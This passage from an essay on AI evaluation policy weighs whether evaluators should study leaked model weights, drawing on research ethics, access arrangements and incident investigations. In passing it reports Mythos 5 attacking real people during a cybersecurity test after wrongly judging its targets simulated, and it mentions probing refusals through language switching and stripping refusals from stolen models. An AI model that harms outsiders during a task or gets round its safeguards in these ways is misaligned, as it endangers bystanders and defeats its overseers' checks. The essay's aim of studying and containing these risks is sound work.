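Choosing a grader of unrelated lineage should also weaken any transfer, though Tang and colleagues' results show that this may not prevent it. The team has to confirm that the lineage is unrelated, because published records can be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that a set of Pythia models released as having different starting weights actually shared the same ones, so they had to train their own. Where both sets of weights are available, the evaluators could ask the examining team to run a provenance test.

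Assistants need a different precaution because they may have learned the leaked material before the evaluation began. A team could use an assistant whose training ended before the leak. The team would need to know when the material first became available, which may be before the well-known leak. Fortune reported that Claude Code had already exposed its source in February 2025, so a model trained on data up to the end of that year could have learned from an early version. The developer's documents are a better guide to the cutoff than the assistant's own answers, which can vary. An assistant that can search the web has no effective cutoff, so the team has to turn search off.

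If a model's training data is public, the team can check it more directly by searching the data for leaked documents and news about them. But a search for particular phrases may miss a paraphrase, and the developers of the most capable assistants do not publish their training data. Using a less capable assistant might lead to worse tests, a serious drawback when the better one may never have seen the leak.

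Logging every prompt and answer takes little effort and can catch some mistakes. Blanchard had told Claude to base nothing on the old library's code and had started it in an empty folder, but the project's surviving written plan shows that Claude consulted one of the old files, a list of character sets. Without that record, outsiders would have had only the instruction as evidence. However, a log of what an assistant read during the work does not show what it had learned in training.

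A log lets the reviewer put the evaluators' questions to an older assistant that cannot have seen the leak. Suppose the original assistant suggests testing whether refusals fail when a request switches language in nine of ten fresh sessions, while the older assistant suggests it in one of ten. If both were equally likely to suggest it, a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would happen only about once in 1,800 tries. The reviewer would then mark the idea as possibly derived from the leak. If both assistants suggest it regularly, the leak was not needed to think of it, and the test can stay in the record as independent.

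However, the newer assistant may just be better at thinking of tests. A fairer comparison would use two versions of one model that differ only in whether their training data included the leaked material, but few people outside a large AI company could produce such a pair.

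## Should evaluators use leaked weights at all?

Learning from a leak safely requires lawyers, isolated machines, two separate teams and a check on every AI assistant. An evaluator could avoid most of this work by refusing leaked material. She could also use it openly and defend the choice on ethical grounds, or use it under a two-team protocol. Or she could seek the same knowledge without the leak, by getting the developer's permission or studying models whose weights anyone may download.

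### The case for refusing

A flat refusal is easy to follow and explain, and it gives thieves no reward. In October 2015, hackers published the entire database of Patreon, a website where people fund artists and other projects. Two researchers, Poor and Davidson, had been collecting data from Patreon's public pages and wanted the rest. According to Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, they decided against using the leaked data because they might have read private messages by accident, the users had not consented, and a published study might have made the crime look legitimate. "We want this data but we don't need it," they wrote, as quoted by Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025) in *Ethical Conundrums*.

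Evaluators also have a security reason to refuse leaked weights, because every laboratory that stores a copy gives thieves another place to steal one. Another reason is that evaluators depend on developers for access, and a developer would be less likely to grant it to someone who had just published a study of its stolen model.

The drawback of refusing is that the public has to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do, while people who want to misuse it can still run it. How much this matters depends on what else evaluators can study.

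Evaluators who refused to use the leaked LLaMA weights lost little. Researchers could apply to Meta for the weights instead of downloading the leaked copy. Stanford's Alpaca team published its training examples and code but at first withheld the model's weights. It later released only the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, which are useless without a copy of LLaMA. This respected Meta's licence, though the differences worked just as well with a leaked copy. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its terms, so safety researchers who had refused the leaked file could then do similar work lawfully.

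No evaluator of AI systems appears to have published a policy on leaked weights. Each would therefore have to decide after a leak, when the file is already online and competitors may already be testing it.

### What research ethics asks for

Researchers in other fields have used stolen data for years, often without explaining why they thought it acceptable. Thomas and colleagues examined 28 works on data from hacks, leaks and accidental disclosures, including stolen passwords and classified documents. Twenty-four did not mention an ethics board. Boards exempted two of the other four and approved the remaining two only because they also involved surveys or similar research on people. Twelve of the 28 had a section on ethics, and the share in the whole literature may well be lower, because Thomas and colleagues deliberately looked for papers that raised ethical issues.

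Researchers often argued that others had already published work on the same data, or that the data were already public. Thomas and colleagues find neither argument sufficient, because the earlier work may have been unethical or done something different, and a new analysis of public data can still hurt people, for example by identifying them. They give more weight to the arguments that the study does no additional harm, that criminals already use the data and defenders need to catch up, and that the research is impossible without the data.

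The argument about criminals fits leaked weights best. Attackers use stolen password lists to guess other people's passwords, and researchers have used the same lists to design better password rules. Similarly, an evaluator who fine-tunes a leaked model can learn what thieves could get from it and warn the people they might attack. But one group of password researchers also used the lists to test a cracking method that beat the best existing ones. If an evaluator published an effective way to remove a stolen model's refusals, thieves could use it too.

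The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena start from a stricter default. According to EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?*, they consider using hacked data unethical unless a formal assessment finds that the benefits outweigh the risks. In *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (Ienca and Vayena, 2021), they accept that such research may be lawful when the researchers had no part in the hack, but argue that it still needs an ethical justification.

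Waldek and colleagues applied Ienca and Vayena's six conditions to a real project. They wanted to identify online behaviour that precedes far-right violence, using hacked data from the neo-fascist forum Iron March and the social network Gab. The Gab data alone contained more than 40 million posts. The ethics committee at Victoria University in Australia approved the project. The conditions can be adapted to weights, though some change a good deal:

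| Condition | Hacked extremist data | Leaked weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | Better understanding of violent movements could protect the public | The evaluator names a specific danger the study could reduce, and counts the risk of spreading the file |
| No other source | Iron March had closed, and Gab had restricted data collection | The public service, open models and a request for access cannot answer the question |
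| Consent | The researchers sought a waiver, since contacting users could harm both sides | The evaluator asks the developer and records the answer |
| Traceable origin | The researchers described how each dataset became public | The evaluator records where the file came from and checks that it is genuine |
| Privacy | The researchers studied patterns, not individuals | The evaluator does not extract personal details that the model has memorised |
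| Ethics approval | A university committee reviewed the plan | The reviewers also need expertise in security |

The argument about consent changes the most when the leaked material is model weights. Waldek and colleagues could reasonably say that tracking down thousands of extremists to ask for consent was impractical and dangerous. An evaluator with leaked weights usually has only one company to ask, and it is easy to contact. If the company refuses, she may still think the study is justified, but she cannot claim that asking was impossible.

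An ordinary ethics board may also overlook relevant harms. Thomas and colleagues note that ethics review generally considers harm to people or the environment, not to companies. A board might quickly approve a study of weights because it has no human participants, without considering the people a misused model could hurt. It might also disregard the developer's loss of property, which a court would take seriously in a trade secret case.

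Waldek and colleagues' project is a single case, described by the people who applied for approval. It is evidence that a committee can approve a project after careful argument, but not that the six conditions reliably separate good projects from bad ones. Ethical approval also doesn't make the data representative. Thomas and colleagues describe a study of exploit kits, which criminals use to break into computers. The researchers acknowledged that working from leaked code had biased their analysis, partly because some of the code's obfuscation was missing.

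### What a two-team wall would add

The wall improves on open use because fewer people handle the file and less information leaves the clean room. Malware researchers use a simpler version of this practice. Calleja and colleagues collected the source code of 151 malicious programs and, according to Thomas and colleagues, published measurements of the code but not the code itself. Other researchers could check and extend the statistics without receiving working malware.

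An examining team could do the same with a leaked model, so that the evaluators' conclusions would not have to depend on the stolen copy. The provenance record would largely meet Ienca and Vayena's condition on traceable origin.

Separating the teams would still leave both with legal risks, and the protocol works only if evaluators have lawful access to the model. If the developer offers a public service, evaluators can already search it for weaknesses, and the leak only helps them decide where to look first. If the model is unreleased and the developer refuses access, evaluators have nothing to test. The protocol is therefore most useful when a released model has a weakness that is hard to find through the public service but easy to confirm there. Some planted behaviours in *AuditBench* were like this, but nobody knows how common such weaknesses are in commercial models.

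### What authorised access offers

Developers can let evaluators examine a model closely without giving them its weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. The lowest is black-box access with little information about the model. The middle level adds some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and the highest is white-box access with far more information. A developer can provide some of the tools for deeper access through a controlled interface, so the weights never leave its computers.

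Evaluators often get only the lowest level of access, and little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the evaluator Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, urges developers not to let security concerns block safety-critical evaluations.

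Authorised access can still reveal things that a leaked file does not contain. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that AISI received unreleased prototypes of the company's safeguards against biological misuse and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that testers could probe others separately. AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes. Someone with only the stolen weights could have studied the model's refusals but not these outside safeguards. This is OpenAI's own account of a collaboration it was proud of, so it may not be typical.

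AISI also had enough access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 to investigate an alarming incident and publish unflattering findings without needing a leak. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the model attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

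METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had much less control in its investigation of OpenAI's agents that summer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

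METR could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The seven questions the two organisations agreed on did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

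These terms fell short of what METR had asked for a month earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data. METR got the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts. Leaked weights would have supplied the missing model, but not the training data or the transcripts, which were METR's main evidence for what the agents had done. Leaked weights and invited access can therefore help evaluators answer different questions about the same incident.

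Authorised access can also bias an evaluator. METR acknowledged that it wanted companies to keep inviting investigators in, and that this affected judgement calls while it drafted and edited the report, but it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator working from leaked weights has no such relationship to protect, although she may be tempted to exaggerate her findings to justify using them.

The most serious weakness of authorised access is that a developer can withdraw it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes how Anthropic left AISI out of testing before the model's launch on September 1, 2026, although AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Reports later that month said both companies might withhold new models. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this would be Anthropic's second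 refusal in a month.

Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the White House had asked the companies to keep new models from British testers until US officials had checked them. On October 12, the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" about testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. The British system is voluntary, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan has not ruled out a law.

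From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers in the state to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. But this requirement does not give other evaluators access to the model, and an auditor who mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety plan may never need to examine the weights.

Evaluators can study models with openly released weights without an invitation from the developer. Anyone can repeat an experiment on these models, which makes them the best place to develop methods. But testing an open model cannot establish whether a particular closed model is dangerous.

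Evaluators don't need leaked weights for most questions. They can develop a method on open models and ask the developer of the closed model for access. If the developer refuses, they can test the model through its public service and report what they could not examine.

### When the developer denies a danger

Suppose that people who have run a leaked, unreleased model say it gives working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The developer denies this and has refused every request for outside testing. The case for using leaked material is much stronger here because the danger is serious, no lawful source can confirm it, and the public would otherwise have only the developer's word.

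The Panama Papers are a precedent for using stolen documents to expose wrongdoing. In 2015, someone leaked the internal database of the law firm Mossack Fonseca to a German newspaper, and journalists used it to reveal tax evasion and other crimes. Thomas and colleagues see a substantial public interest in the release and report that Europol identified 3,500 criminals among the firm's clients. They also point out that some clients had done nothing wrong.

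An evaluator has two problems that the journalists did not. First, the developer's denial may be accurate if it refers to a planned product with filters that the leaked file lacks, so a dangerous file would not prove that the developer lied. Second, publicity can increase the danger. After someone released the source code of Mirai, a program for hijacking internet-connected devices, criminals used it to build many new networks of hijacked devices. If evaluators publicly announced that a stolen model can help make a pathogen, people who want to make one would learn which file to download.

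The evaluator should therefore begin with a confidential report to a government body that can test AI systems. She can do this without downloading the weights. The report can say where the file is circulating, who made the claim, what kind of request reportedly works and how often, but leave out the instructions. If she already has the file, she can add a cryptographic hash, which identifies it without reproducing it. In the United States, a public agency has more freedom than a private team to examine the file because it is exempt from trade secret claims. An agency with authorised access, as AISI has to some models, could test the same requests on the developer's own copy and would not need the leaked one.

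She should see a lawyer before sending the report. US whistleblower immunity applies only to suspected violations of law, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law.

In most cases she should also tell the developer, which can fix the model and warn its customers. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. By contrast, in 2010 a group called Goatse Security discovered that an AT&T web service revealed iPad owners' email addresses, collected 114,000 of them and gave them to the news site Gawker without telling AT&T. Thomas and colleagues object that the group took far more data than it needed to prove the flaw. A court sentenced one member to 41 months in prison, though an appeals court later overturned the conviction because prosecutors had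 brought the case in the wrong state.

A report may achieve nothing if the agency lacks the power to demand access or doesn't want to quarrel with an important company. The evaluator can set a date after which she will publish, as security researchers often do with software flaws, and approach other agencies and countries in the meantime.

If nobody acts, a private study of the leaked weights may be justified as a last resort. Thomas and colleagues accept that research can occasionally be illegal but still ethical, provided the researchers are open about it and have an ethics board's approval, and both they and their institutions are willing to accept the consequences. The study should answer only the disputed question, using experts who can judge whether the instructions would work. The published report should give the result and the evidence that the file is genuine, but not the weights,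 the prompts or the model's answers. A second team would have no lawful model to test, so the researchers could not present their finding as independent of the leak.
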